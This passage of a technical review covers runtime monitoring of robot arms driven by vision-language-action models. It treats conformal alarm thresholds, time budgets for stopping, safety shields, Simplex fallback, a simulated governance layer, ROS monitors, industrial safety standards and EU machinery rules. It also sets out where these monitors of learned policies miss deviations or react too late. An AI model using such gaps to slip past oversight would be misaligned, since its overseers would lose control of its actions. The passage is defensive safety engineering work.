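| 10% | none | 0 of 14 | – | – | 50% |
| 15% | 15% | 7 of 14 | 86% | 71% | 14% |
| 20% | 35% | 7 of 14 | 71% | 57% | 21% |
| 25% | 35% | 8 of 14 | 75% | 75% | 7% |
| 30% | 45% | 7 of 14 | 86% | 57% | 0% |
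| 40% | 55% | 10 of 14 | 60% | 80% | 0% |
| 50% | 65% | 10 of 14 | 40% | 90% | 0% |

At false alarm targets from 15% to 50%, Learn-then-Test certified no threshold in 4 to 7 of the 14 runs. When it did certify one, the target held on unseen tasks in 40% to 86% of runs, compared with at most 21% for max-conformal calibration and at most 29% for functional conformal thresholds. None of the three methods offers a guarantee on unseen tasks, because those rollouts are not exchangeable with the calibration data.

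The certified thresholds' advantage probably comes largely from caution. With a false alarm target of 20%, they produced false alarms in 15.5% of successful unseen rollouts and caught 37.0% of failures early. Max-conformal calibration with a 10% target performed almost the same, with 15.6% false alarms and 35.3% of failures caught early. An engineer could therefore get similar behaviour from max-conformal calibration by setting the target to half the acceptable false alarm rate. Learn-then-Test also provides a tested statement about detections on familiar tasks, and gives no such statement when the data cannot support one.

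The percentages are also imprecise. Six of the 14 runs shared only two sets of unseen tasks. Podolinsky and colleagues describe the results as trends, and they could not run the same analysis on the physical robot, where each run had only 12 to 14 successful rollouts for calibration.

Bounding both error rates also gives a lower bound on the positive predictive value, the share of alarms that are true. This bound was between 58% and 71% on LIBERO-X, where 58% of the rollouts failed. The 71% corresponds to targets of 20% for false alarms and 35% for early detection. If only 2% of rollouts failed, as in the bench example, the same targets would guarantee a positive predictive value of just 3.4%. Even at the better rates that VLA-TuG achieved on familiar tasks, 10.4% for false alarms and 58.1% for early detection, only about one alarm in ten would be true.

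## Can the alarm come in time, and what should the robot do then?

Podolinsky and colleagues counted an alarm as early if it came at or before the start of the failure. On a physical robot, an alarm at the start of the failure can still be too late, because the monitor needs time to produce a result and the arm needs time to stop.

### The time budget

A monitor can prevent harm only if four delays fit into the time that remains. The sensors have to record the movement, the monitor has to compute a score, a decision rule has to turn the score into an alarm, and the arm has to come to rest:

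$$t_{\text{sense}}+t_{\text{infer}}+t_{\text{decide}}+t_{\text{stop}}\;<\;t_{\text{harm}}=\frac{d}{v}$$

Here *d* is the distance left to the place where the harm would occur, and *v* is the arm's speed. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of the field, states the condition in words: detection and response together must take less time than the hazard takes to become unrecoverable.

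Suppose the arm is 11 cm from the forbidden bin and moving at 0.25 m/s, so it would reach the bin in 440 ms. In the two-bin calculation, the forbidden bin had a probability of 76% at this point. If the newest camera image is 50 ms old and the arm takes 100 ms to brake, 290 ms remain for inference and decision. The formula gives slightly too little time, because a braking arm covers only about half the distance it would at full speed. Allowing for this gives 340 ms.

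Some decision rules alone take longer than that. Srivastava and Aqlan's monitor waits for ten consecutive high scores, which takes half a second on a robot running at 20 steps a second. The CUSUM rule took 1.3 seconds on average when it required a lead of six reports. Rules like these can work on the bench only if the evidence starts to build up much earlier in the reach.

The next table lists the inference times from earlier tests and how far the arm would move during each one. The tests ran on different computers, so only the orders of magnitude are comparable.

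| Check | Time per check | Distance covered at 0.25 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal-logic formula over 1,000 samples, in Python | 0.85 ms | 0.2 mm |
| Small detector on a VLA's features (Hide-and-Seek) | 1 ms | 0.25 mm |
| One π0.5 call, including VLA-FAIL's scores | 78 ms | 2 cm |
| One X-VLA call, including VLA-FAIL's scores | 139 ms | 3.5 cm |
| Qwen3-VL-8B judging the scene | 2.3 s | 58 cm |
| GPT-4o judging a video | 14 s | 3.5 m |

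The small detector alone runs well within the available time. It needs features that only a VLA call produces, so its real delay is closer to 80 or 140 ms, but that is still fast enough. Qwen3-VL-8B would take almost as long as the entire 60 cm movement to return a result, and GPT-4o would take nearly six times as long as the movement.

Most of these figures are averages, and *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns against relying on averages for anything safety-related. If one check in a hundred takes 400 ms because the graphics card is busy, the monitor will miss the deadline that time, however accurate it is. The survey recommends specifying an update rate, a threshold, a response and a deadline for every condition the robot monitors.

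### Where to put the check

An engineer can check the plan before the arm moves, each action chunk before the controller executes it, or the movement itself.

A plan check that takes 14 seconds before the arm moves delays the delivery but does not endanger the vial, and it can catch a plan that names the wrong bin. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) cites RoboGuard, a filter for the plans of robots controlled by language models, which reduced the execution of unsafe plans from 92% to below 2.5%. It also cites SafeAgentBench, a benchmark in which even the most cautious planner refused only 10% of hazardous tasks. That low refusal rate is a good reason to keep the filter separate from the planner.

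A plan check can't detect anything that goes wrong later. Qin and colleagues simulated two plan filters, one modelled on RoboGuard and the other on a similar system, AutoRT. Both intercepted as many unauthorised requests as their own, more elaborate system, but neither detected any violation that began during execution. A VLA may also depart from an acceptable plan, as DeepThinkVLA's gripper often did.

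Checking each chunk gives the monitor a short look ahead. A chunk of 16 actions at 20 steps a second covers 0.8 seconds, or 20 cm of travel at 0.25 m/s, so when the arm is 11 cm from the forbidden bin, the chunk may already contain the command to open the gripper. Before the gripper opens, the monitor can add up the commanded shifts to work out where it would be at that moment. If the policy computes the next chunk while the arm is executing the previous one, a fast check adds little or no delay.

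However, the chunk contains only commands, not their results, so it does not show that the vial is about to slip or that a colleague has just swapped the bins. Earlier in the reach, it may not distinguish the goals, as Jang and colleagues found.

A monitor that observes the movement itself can detect a slip, a swapped bin or a person stepping in. It is also the latest of the three checks, because the arm keeps moving during all four delays.

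A check after the movement is too late for that vial but can protect the next one. *PhyAgentOS* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a gripper that closes on empty air while every layer of the software reports success. The arm follows its trajectory within tolerance, the predicted state matches the observation, and no tool call returns an error. The system therefore includes a verifier that uses collected evidence to judge whether the task succeeded, failed or needs a new plan. During the task, the system also monitors a heartbeat, a regular signal that a process is still running. On the bench, a heartbeat alone would not detect the error, because it would continue normally while the arm carried the vial to the wrong bin.

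### Steps that cannot be undone

Arriving over the wrong bin does no harm if the gripper stays closed. The release is the irreversible step, and an engineer can require a separate check before it. The arm then waits over the bin until the check is complete, so the 0.44-second deadline no longer applies.

Slow checks are usable if the robot runs them only before each release. If it delivers one vial a minute, waiting 2.3 seconds for Qwen3-VL-8B each time takes up about 4% of its working time. Waiting 14 seconds for GPT-4o would take up 23%, which is probably too much for ordinary vials but might be acceptable for an irreplaceable sample. Running the same check on every chunk would nearly stop the arm.

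The check has to come before the robot starts pouring or cutting. The robot can wait while holding a full beaker upright, but not once liquid is running out. The result also has to remain valid until the robot acts, so a check based on an image taken before someone moved the bins is useless.

Recognising such a step can be difficult with a VLA. Opening the gripper is a separate command that a monitor can intercept, but a pour is a series of small rotations, none of which looks decisive. An engineer would have to choose a limit, for example that the arm may not tilt an open container by more than 20° without clearance. Some harms involve no such step. For example, an arm can gradually carry solvent too close to a heater, and only a fast monitor can stop it in time.

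### From reporting a violation to preventing it

Runtime verification detects a violation and reports it. Runtime enforcement also changes what the system does, by blocking the offending action or replacing it with another. If a verification monitor raises an alarm when the robot releases the vial, the alarm is correct but too late to save the vial, whereas an enforcement monitor keeps the gripper closed.

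*Failure Handling in BDI Plans via Runtime Enforcement* (Ferrando and Cardoso, 2023) adds enforcement to belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents, programs that choose from a library of hand-written plans according to their current beliefs and goals. A programmer attaches a temporal-logic formula to a plan, and the system turns the formula into a safety shield. The shield checks every command before the agent executes it, for as long as the plan and any sub-plans run, whereas an ordinary precondition applies only at the start of a plan.

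If a command would violate the formula, the shield blocks it, returns the program to its state before the plan, and lets the agent try another plan for the same goal. It also records the plans already tried, so that the agent does not repeat the failed one forever. The shield only excludes options, without adding knowledge of how to achieve the goal. If no alternative is left, the plan fails.

Returning a robot's program to an earlier state does not put the vial back where it was. As Qin and colleagues point out, software cannot cancel a physical change symbolically, so the robot has to restore a safe state by moving. The method also depends on a library of plans, which a VLA does not have. If a shield blocks a VLA's reach for the right bin, the next action chunk may be another reach for the same bin.

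A shield for a moving arm also has to look ahead, because blocking a command doesn't remove the arm's momentum. An action is safe only if the arm could still stop in time after taking it. At 0.25 m/s, the arm moves 1.25 cm in each 50 ms step and needs another 1.25 cm to brake. A shield that guards the space above the right bin can therefore allow the next step as long as the arm is at least 2.5 cm from that space. If the arm starts 11 cm away, the shield allows seven steps and then brakes, and the arm stops 1 cm from the boundary.

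This shield doesn't need to infer the goal, but it also stops an arm that is merely taking a detour. If the arm sometimes has to cross the space above the right bin, guarding only the release works better.

### Simplex and the way back

The Simplex architecture, which dates from the 1990s, applies the same idea to a whole controller. It combines a capable but unverified main controller with a simpler backup that engineers have verified thoroughly. A decision module monitors the system's state and switches to the backup while the backup can still keep the system safe. On the bench, the VLA would be the main controller. The backup might be able to brake, hold the vial and retreat, but not complete the delivery.

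After an alarm, control has to return to the main controller at some point so the robot can resume its work. If the module switched back as soon as the arm left the danger zone, the main controller could steer it straight back in, and the two controllers would keep alternating. The usual remedy is to make the condition for switching back stricter than the one for switching to the backup. For instance, the backup could take over at 2.5 cm and return control only after the arm has been at least 10 cm away for one second.

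This works for temporary faults, such as a single bad camera image. But a VLA that was heading for the right-hand bin will probably head there again from 10 cm away, because moving to a safe position doesn't correct its goal. After a goal deviation, the condition for returning control to the policy also has to include a check of the goal. The technician could confirm or restate the instruction, or the policy could be required to produce a plan or a chunk that passes the goal check. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends resuming only when the problem has gone and the robot's authority to act has been renewed. It also recommends limiting automatic recovery attempts, since each one adds wear, delay and work for people.

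### A governance layer in simulation

Qin and colleagues combined most of these mechanisms in a runtime governance layer, software that sits between an agent and the robot and controls which of the agent's requests the robot carries out. The agent requests named capabilities, such as navigating or grasping. Each comes with a description of its preconditions, expected results, required permissions, risk and options for reversal. The layer can allow a request, modify it (for example, by reducing speed), deny it or refer it to a person. While the robot acts, a watcher checks for violations, and a recovery manager chooses the response.

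In 1,000 simulated trials with a robot arm on a mobile base, the layer intercepted 96.2% of unauthorised actions, compared with 59.5% for a fixed set of rules. When conditions changed during execution, it reduced unsafe continuation, in which the robot carries on despite a violation, from 100% to 22.2%. With the layer, the robot recovered from failures in 91.4% of trials according to one version of the paper and 90.7% according to a later one, compared with about a third without it.

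These figures depend heavily on how the simulation generated and detected violations. A random generator picked the capability and one of four environments, then injected a problem, such as excessive force, too many retries, entry into a forbidden zone or a person coming close. The watcher detected each violation with a preset probability of 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9, depending on the environment, and did not have to recognise the problem from camera images. These probabilities average 0.60, close to the measured detection rate of 61.3%.

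The experiment therefore shows what a robot could do with alarms of a given quality, but not how good the alarms would be. Qin and colleagues address this by raising the detection setting from 0 to 1, which reduced unsafe continuation from 79.6% to zero. They also note that a continuing violation gives the monitor several chances to detect it. If each check independently had a 0.3 probability of detecting a violation, five checks would catch 83% of violations. But a monitor that misidentifies the robot's goal is likely to repeat the error, so five checks may be hardly better than one.

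Detected violations (61.3%) and unsafe continuations (22.2%) add up to 83.5%. The remaining 16.5% are probably mostly cases where a person came close, because the watcher is designed to ignore people except in the environment that robots share with them. Overall, it detected only 24.8% of the cases where a person came close. The 22.2% may therefore understate how often the robot continued when it should not have.

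The layer rejected none of the roughly 500 legitimate requests. Qin and colleagues attribute this to the clear boundary between permitted and forbidden requests in the simulation, and expect false rejections in practice. The simulation also replaced human approval with a randomly drawn answer. It did not test sensor noise, communication delays, real hardware or the judgement of real supervisors. The rules themselves took less than a microsecond, so their speed is unlikely to be a problem. Messages between software components on a real robot would typically add 0.1 to 0.5 ms per call.

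For goal consistency, the main gap is that the method relies on named capabilities. On the bench, the agent could request "place the vial in the left bin", and the layer would rightly approve it. If a VLA then took the vial to the right bin, the watcher would have to detect the error, and the experiment doesn't measure whether it could. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't directly fit policies that turn images straight into movements. For these, they suggest limits on speed and workspace, or a planner that calls the learned policy as one of its capabilities.

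### When stopping is the wrong response

Halting is a reasonable default for a fixed arm holding a closed vial, but other robots and tasks need a different response. A two-legged robot keeps its balance by moving, so freezing its joints mid-step can make it fall. A suction gripper drops its load if a stop cuts power to its pump. An arm that freezes while pouring leaves the beaker tilted, and the liquid keeps running out.

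Halting the robot removes the danger from its arm's movement, but it can also create a new danger by leaving a process half finished. If the robot stops after adding one reagent but before starting the stirrer, the mixture may overheat before a technician arrives.

Stopping is not always safe, so *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* replaces the universal safe stop with a minimum-risk condition that depends on the robot and the task. The robot may stand still, make a controlled retreat, set down its load, hold on with less force or hand over to a person. Stopping can also be a problem when the monitor crashes. Qin and colleagues' layer halts all actions if it fails, and they admit that this can cause failures in time-critical work.

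### Matching the response to the evidence

A monitor doesn't have to choose between silence and a full stop. The survey recommends scaling the response to the severity of the possible harm and the physical margin that remains. Mild uncertainty may justify another look or a lower speed, while the loss of a critical sensor may require an immediate fallback. For the vial, the responses could look like this:

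| Situation | Response |
|---|---|
| Forbidden bin at 15%, 32 cm away | Slow down and run a slower, more thorough check |
| Forbidden bin at 76%, 11 cm away | Brake, keep the gripper closed and retreat |
| Command to open the gripper over the forbidden bin | Block the command and ask the technician |
| Vial already in the forbidden bin | Block further deliveries and report the error |

Slowing down gives the robot time for a better check. At 0.25 m/s, an arm 32 cm from the bin arrives in 1.28 seconds, before Qwen3-VL-8B can finish its 2.3-second check. At 0.10 m/s, the arm takes 3.2 seconds, which leaves enough time to brake after the check. If the arm turns out to be heading for the correct bin, the false alarm has delayed it by about 1.4 seconds, compared with two minutes for a visit from the technician. Because this delay is so short, the threshold for slowing down can be much lower than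 the threshold for stopping. The slower check still has to be accurate enough to justify the wait, and Qwen3-VL-8B's balanced accuracy of 71% on failed rollouts is not encouraging.

A person cannot help within 0.44 seconds, so the robot has to brake or block the release automatically. People are more useful once the arm is holding still and someone has to decide what the instruction meant. According to the survey, a takeover button offers little protection if the operator lacks the information or time to use it. A handover should include the current task, the detected problem, the available actions and the time left to choose one. For example, the message "Vial held over the right bin, instruction names the left bin, release blocked" is more useful to the technician than a red light.

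### Exits approved in advance

Engineers have to design the fallback in advance, because there is no time to do it after the alarm. *Physical AI Safety* (Gill-Lakhowal, 2026) calls for approved exit states, which specify how a robot should end an action when it loses permission to continue. Some factories may already have suitable exits in their procedures, for example under ISA-88, a standard for controlling batch processes, or PackML, a standard set of machine states from the packaging industry. Gill-Lakhowal advises engineers to check that these exits cover every action the robot can take.

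He also distinguishes withdrawn permission from a fault or a hazard, since a physically safe action can still be unauthorised. Goal deviations are often safe but unauthorised, and in those cases an emergency stop may be more abrupt than necessary.

The right response to an alarm depends on how far the task has progressed. If the arm hasn't picked up the vial, it can stop. If it is carrying the vial, it should keep its grip and return to the rack. During a pour, it should first turn the beaker upright, even though this means moving after the alarm. Each response needs its own check, because returning to the rack could take the arm past the heater.

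Gill-Lakhowal proposes testing the exits by withdrawing permission at random moments and comparing the robot's behaviour with the approved plan. Random withdrawals will rarely occur during the shortest phases, which may be the most dangerous. If the gripper takes 0.2 seconds to open in a 20-second cycle, only about one test in a hundred will fall within that phase, so an engineer should also trigger some withdrawals then on purpose. He also recommends recording how long a withdrawal takes to reach the actuator. For the arm 11 cm from the wrong bin, that delay uses up part of the same 0.44 seconds.

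## How much of this does industrial robotics already do?

For decades, factories have used monitors that automatically stop robots. Engineers know how quickly these monitors act and can calculate how rarely they fail. But most of them detect only physical hazards. To check whether a robot is doing the right job, factories use other equipment, which usually has no safety certificate.

### What a certified robot cell monitors

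The main safety standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, revised in 2025. Part 1 covers the robot, and part 2 covers the cell around it, including the gripper, fences and sensors. The new edition incorporates the rules of ISO/TS 15066, an earlier document on robots that share their workspace with people.

The standard relies on safety functions, certified parts of the control system that keep the machine in a safe state or bring it into one. One function limits the arm's speed, for example to 250 mm/s while a technician inside the fence steers it with a hand-held control. Another limits the force of contact with a person. ISO/TS 15066 gives limits of 140 N for a clamped hand and 65 N for the face. Position functions keep the joints within a permitted range and the arm out of forbidden zones. Door switches, light curtains and laser scanners detect people who enter the cell.

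The electrical standard IEC 60204-1 defines three ways to stop a machine. A category 0 stop cuts the power to the motors immediately. A category 1 stop brings the arm to a controlled stop and then cuts the power. A category 2 stop also brings the arm to a controlled stop but leaves the power on. Category 2 would suit an arm holding a vial over the wrong bin while the technician decides what to do, but the cell then needs another safety function to check that the arm is standing still.

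ISO 13849-1 grades safety functions by performance level (PL), from a to e, according to the average probability of a dangerous failure per hour. A dangerous failure is one that leaves the function unable to act when needed. PL d, a common requirement in robot cells, allows a probability between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a million per hour. The upper limit equals an average of one dangerous failure in about 114 years of continuous operation. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, uses safety integrity levels (SIL), and SIL 2 covers the same range as PL d.

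Engineers calculate the probability from component failure rates, the share of faults that self-tests detect, and the circuit layout. A typical PL d design has two channels that measure the same quantity separately and stop the robot if they disagree, so one broken sensor cannot disable the function.

### The protective separation distance

A robot can work near people without a fence if it always stops before a person can reach it. The distance at which it has to begin stopping is the protective separation distance. With constant speeds, the formula from ISO/TS 15066 becomes:

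$$S_p=v_h\,(T_r+T_s)+v_r\,T_r+S_s+C+Z_d+Z_r$$

The person approaches at speed *v*ₕ, usually set to a walking speed of 1.6 m/s, and the robot moves towards them at speed *v*ᵣ. *T*ᵣ is the reaction time of the sensors and controller, *T*ₛ is the time the arm needs to stop, and *S*ₛ is the distance it covers while braking. *C* is how far a hand can reach into the sensor's field before the sensor detects it. *Z*_d and *Z*ᵣ allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

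The table compares a fast arm, which moves at 1.0 m/s and stops in 0.3 seconds, with the arm on the bench, which moves at 0.25 m/s and stops in 0.1 seconds. The reaction time is 0.1 seconds for both.

| Part of the distance | Fast arm | Bench arm |
|---|---|---|
| Person walking during reaction and stopping | 0.64 m | 0.32 m |
| Robot moving before it reacts | 0.10 m | 0.03 m |
| Robot braking | 0.15 m | 0.01 m |
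| Reaching into the sensor's field | 0.20 m | 0.20 m |
| Position errors | 0.12 m | 0.12 m |
| Total | 1.21 m | 0.68 m |

The bench arm moves at a quarter of the speed but still needs more than half the distance, because most of the distance depends on the person and the sensors.

This calculation is similar to the time budget for the vial, but it doesn't involve predicting the person's intentions. The formula assumes that the person walks straight at the robot, even if they are only passing by. Like the shield around the right bin, this worst-case rule is simple and reliable, but it also stops the robot when nothing was about to go wrong.

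### A wrong part at a permitted speed

Suppose a robot fits rubber seals into pumps. Two trays hold seals of the same size, but only one kind withstands solvent. The arm takes a seal from the wrong tray and moves it at 0.8 m/s, below the 1.0 m/s limit. It stays inside its permitted zone, presses the seal in with less than the maximum permitted force, and nobody is nearby. The safety functions all work correctly and none triggers a stop, but the pump leaks a month later.

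The safety controller could not have detected this, because none of its inputs shows which seal the arm is holding. For the same reason, it would miss an arm that gently lowers a vial into the wrong bin.

A position limit can enforce a goal only when the goal always forbids the same place. If nothing ever belongs in the right bin, an engineer can declare the space above it a forbidden zone, and a certified safety function will keep the robot out. This doesn't work if some vials belong in the right bin. Some safety controllers can switch between zones, but the signal that selects the zone then has to be as reliable as the safety function that enforces it.

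### Industrial checks on the task itself

Factories do catch wrong parts, mostly with the programmable logic controller (PLC), the industrial computer that coordinates the machines in a cell. Several kinds of check bear on the goal:

- A sequence check starts each step only after a sensor has confirmed the previous one, for example that the old seal is out before the new one goes in.
- An interlock blocks an action while a condition is missing. A press cannot close until the arm has left it.
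- Part identification uses a barcode, a radio tag or a camera to compare the part with the order. A holder that only the correct part fits does the same job mechanically.
- Recipe control stores the materials, quantities and steps for each product, and loads the robot program that belongs to the current order.

Some cells also check the result. An electric screwdriver can record the torque and angle of every screw, and the PLC rejects the product if a value falls outside its allowed range.

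On the bench, a scanner could read the vial's barcode. The PLC could then look up the correct bin and pass on the command to open the gripper only if the arm is above that bin. This enforces the same rule, **G**(*release* → *over_left*), with a barcode and a lookup table instead of a neural network.

These checks work because the engineer knows the task before production starts. Each product has its own program, each part has its own tray, and the engineer can place a sensor at every point where a mix-up is likely. Comparing the goal with the specification then only requires checking that the number of the running program matches the program number on the order.

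A VLA takes its task from an instruction it may not have seen before, and its actions have no step numbers. An interlock before an irreversible step can still help if someone can specify in advance which condition it should check. Most of these checks also run in the ordinary part of the PLC, without a performance level, because they are meant to protect the product rather than the workers.

### Runtime verification for the Robot Operating System

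The Robot Operating System (ROS) gives a monitor more freedom in what it can check than a PLC does. A ROS program consists of nodes, which are separate processes that exchange messages. A topic carries a stream of messages, such as camera images, to any node that subscribes to it. A service lets one node send a request to another and wait for the response. Monitors can read and sometimes block this traffic.

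ROS nodes find each other through a directory called the ROS Master. ROSRV, an early tool from 2014, replaces the Master with its own version, which routes messages through monitors. ROSMonitoring (2020) leaves the Master unchanged. The engineer lists the channels to watch in a configuration file, and a generator creates monitor nodes and redirects those channels through them. A separate program, the oracle, checks the messages against the specified property, so an engineer can switch temporal logics without changing the robot's software. The monitor can either log a violation or filter out the offending message.

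*ROSMonitoring 2.0* (Ghaffari Saadat, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) added support for services and a way to put messages back in the order in which the nodes sent them. The example was a drone's battery system, in which one node reported the charge, a second classified it as healthy, low or critical, and a third switched coloured lights. One property required every status message to match an earlier battery reading. The status often reached the monitor before the reading it was based on, which caused frequent false alarms. Once the messages were put back in order, every verdict was correct.

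But reordering was slow because the monitor held back all messages until every channel had delivered at least one. The second request to change the lights came only at the 60th battery reading. At 25 readings a second, earlier messages may have waited up to 2.4 seconds, much longer than the 0.44 seconds available to stop the vial. Ghaffari Saadat and colleagues recommend reordering for safety-critical systems where time matters less.

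*Monitoring ROS2* (Perez, Mavridou and colleagues, 2022) describes a NASA toolchain for generating monitors that always finish in a predictable time, whereas ROSRV's handlers can contain any code and may take any amount of time. The user writes a requirement in restricted English, for example that if an aircraft motor draws too much current for 10 seconds in strong wind, the current must fall below the limit within another 10 seconds. FRET translates the requirement into temporal logic, and Ogma and Copilot turn the formula into a C program. The program runs as a ROS2 node that reports violations but does not block messages.

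### Checking the goal of a ROS 2 action

ROS 2, the current version, has a third kind of communication, called an action, that suits goal monitoring better than topics or services. Actions are used for longer jobs, such as driving to a position or moving an arm. The client sends an explicit goal, which the server accepts or rejects. The server sends feedback while the job runs and returns a result at the end. The client can ask the server to cancel. Each goal has its own identifier, which appears in all of these messages.

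ROS 2 builds an action from three services and two topics. *ROSMonitoring in Action* (Paltrinieri and Ferrando, 2026) extends ROSMonitoring to treat these five channels as one action. The monitor uses goal identifiers to match each message to its goal, and it tracks which goals are active.

Blocking an action takes more care than dropping a message. If the monitor simply discarded a goal request, the client would wait for a reply that never came. If it discarded the feedback, the robot would carry on without the client seeing it. The monitor therefore responds differently at each stage:

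| Where the violation occurs | What the monitor does | What happens to the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Goal request | Returns a rejection without contacting the server | It never starts |
| Server's acceptance | Asks the server to cancel and tells the client that the goal was rejected | It may have started briefly |
| Feedback or status | Tries to cancel the goal and withholds the message | It stops if the server cancels |
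| Request for the result | Returns "unknown" | It carries on |
| Result | Returns "aborted" | The action has already ended |

The case study used a simulated mobile robot with an arm. Standard ROS packages controlled the wheels and the arm separately, and neither used the other's state. Paltrinieri and Ferrando wrote three rules in temporal logic. Under these rules, the robot may start driving only with its arm folded or in a carrying position, and while driving it may not start a new arm movement or open its gripper.

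In one test, the robot was carrying a box five metres when, after two metres, a program sent it a request to open the gripper. Without the monitor, the robot dropped the box, but with the monitor running, the gripper stayed closed and the robot drove on to its destination. In another test, the monitor rejected a request to move the arm while the robot was driving, and the robot accepted a new request for the same movement after it arrived. The robot was not told to drive with its arm in a forbidden position in either test, so the first rule never had to block anything.

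On the bench, a similar rule could check each request before the arm moves and reject any that would place a vial in the right bin. This would catch a planner that requests the wrong bin, but not a VLA that accepts the goal "left bin" and then moves to the right one. Feedback can help if it includes the gripper's measured position, since the monitor could then apply the distance formulas from goal recognition. Feedback containing only "70% complete" would be the same for either bin.

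A cancellation is also weaker than a protective stop. It is a request to the software that controls the arm, and the protocol does not guarantee how quickly the arm will stop.

Paltrinieri and Ferrando measured the monitor's overhead with a program that computes Fibonacci numbers as its "action". They ran 7,600 combinations of settings, five times each, with and without the monitor. The oracle approved every message without evaluating a formula, so the figures cover only the time spent intercepting and passing on messages. The median run took 6.5 times as long with the monitor. In the largest test, 400 actions took 8.8 seconds with the monitor and 0.9 seconds without it.

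These ratios look worse than they would on a robot, because a Fibonacci action finishes almost at once. Each of the 400 actions took about 20 ms longer, which is 0.2% of a ten-second arm movement. But more feedback adds overhead, and all of a monitor's channels share one connection to the oracle. The benchmark ran one action at a time, so it did not measure how long a message might wait when several actions run together.

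### Field tests and where the evidence comes from

Caldas, Piñera García and colleagues (2024), in *Runtime Verification and Field-based Testing for ROS-based Robotic Systems*, drew up 20 guidelines for checking robots outside the laboratory. They reviewed 27 papers, searched 1,088 software repositories for examples, and asked practitioners and researchers whether each guideline was useful, clear and applicable. Most of the 55 respondents agreed, but the team had sent more than 1,000 emails, so those who replied were probably people with an interest in the subject.

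One guideline is to work out, before adding a monitor, how much delay the robot can tolerate. If a controller has to send a command every 50 ms and already needs 42 ms, only 8 ms remain for monitoring. Another guideline is to keep a consistent clock across the whole system. One respondent warned that computer clocks occasionally jump, which could make a deadline monitor raise a false alarm or miss a violation. Other guidelines are to inject faults and to record real runs so that engineers can replay them. Both would suit goal monitoring, since an engineer could swap the bins or change the goal in a message, and then replay the recording with each new version of the monitor.

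Little of the evidence for these tools comes from factories. The battery system was a small demonstration, the mobile robot was a simulation, and Perez and colleagues give a worked example but no test on a robot. They also describe Robonaut2, a humanoid robot on the International Space Station whose control system froze after a fault and waited for instructions from the ground. Later work showed that R2U2, a monitor that can run on a separate programmable chip, could identify such faults in real time. The clearest industrial case is MARVer, a system for detecting hazards and security attacks on industrial robots, which Ghaffari Saadat and colleagues mention as an application of ROSMonitoring. None of these projects reports how often its monitor fails over years of production.

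### How the two traditions compare

| | Certified safety functions | ROS monitors |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Dedicated safety controller, often with two channels | Usually ordinary software on the robot's computers; R2U2 can use its own chip |
| Evidence of reliability | Calculated failure rate and an assessment against a standard | Proofs about the formula, case studies and benchmarks |
| Response time | Known worst case, including the stop | Predictable computation with Copilot; measured averages with ROSMonitoring |
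| What they can express | Limits on speed, force, position and distance | Any property of the messages, including order, deadlines and goals |

ROS monitors and safety controllers work together fairly well. A monitor can detect that the arm is working on the wrong order and send a stop request to the safety controller, which stops the arm with its own hardware. If the monitor misses the error, the vial may end up in the wrong bin, but the limits on speed and distance still protect the technician. Paltrinieri and Ferrando cite a similar design called Safe-ROS, which separates a robot's normal control from safety functions that engineers can verify independently.

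In this arrangement, the stop is certified but the decision to request it is not. If a wrong delivery could injure someone, such as solvent poured near a heater, that decision would also need a performance level.

### Why a learned monitor is hard to certify

Performance levels describe how often equipment breaks. The calculation behind them assumes that a working safety function detects the hazard, as a working door switch detects an open door. A neural network can miss a wrong delivery even when every component works. Two copies of the network will also make the same mistake when given the same images, so adding a second copy does not help the way adding a second door switch would.

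IEC 61508 deals with design errors by requiring a disciplined development process, in which engineers trace each requirement to the code that fulfils it. They cannot do this for a neural network, because no one can point to the weights that distinguish, for example, the left bin from the right one. The 2010 edition of the standard advises against using artificial intelligence to correct faults at SIL 2 and above.

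Testing alone would take too long. To show with 95% confidence that dangerous failures occur less than once in a million hours, engineers would need about three million hours of operation without a dangerous failure. Running day and night, that would take a single robot 342 years, or a fleet of 100 more than three years. The test conditions would have to match those of later use, and engineers would have to restart the test if they retrained the network.

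The required accuracy is just as demanding. Suppose the bench arm delivers one vial a minute and 2% of deliveries deviate, or 1.2 an hour. To miss fewer than one deviation in a million hours, the monitor could miss only about one in every 1.2 million deviations. VLA-TuG raised an early alarm in 58.1% of failures on familiar tasks. The comparison is loose, because a performance level does not normally cover errors of this kind, but the gap is too large for better training alone to close soon. Making deviations much rarer, or adding an interlock that does not depend on the network, seems more promising.

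ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) have begun to address the problem. Their technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) sorts AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards can cover the first, the second needs additional methods, and no known methods are sufficient for the third. The follow-up project, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to turn this into requirements, guidance and worked examples. A technical specification has less standing than a full international standard, and this one would not by itself give a learned monitor a performance level.

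### The rules as of October 2026

The European Union's new Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a directive from 2006. It requires an outside body to assess safety components that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". How far this covers a network that no longer changes after training is open to interpretation. Industry representatives asked for the AI provisions to start at least 24 months later, according to the machine safety consultancy IBF Solutions. In August 2026, *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows occupational risks in Europe, still gave January 2027 as the start date.

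Under Regulation 2026/1744, an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026, the high-risk rules of the EU's AI Act do not apply directly to machinery. Without the amendment, machines with AI safety components would have come under both those rules and the Machinery Regulation. The European Commission must instead add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation. According to *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, these must apply by 2 August 2028 and reflect the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems, including those on quality management, logs and reporting serious incidents. Until then, manufacturers can use standards written for the AI Act to show that their machines comply.

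Opinions differ on what this means for safety in the meantime. EUROGIP notes that lawmakers wanted to reorganise the duties rather than remove them, and that the machinery rules on health and safety still apply in full. *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, an opinion piece in Social Europe, calls the period a "two-year limbo" and argues that standards cannot replace protections missing from the law. It gives the example of a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a worker and leaves no record of why.

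Many goal monitors may fall outside these rules because the Machinery Regulation defines a safety component by the danger its failure would pose to people. A monitor that only keeps vials out of the wrong bin would probably not qualify, but one that keeps solvent away from a heater might.

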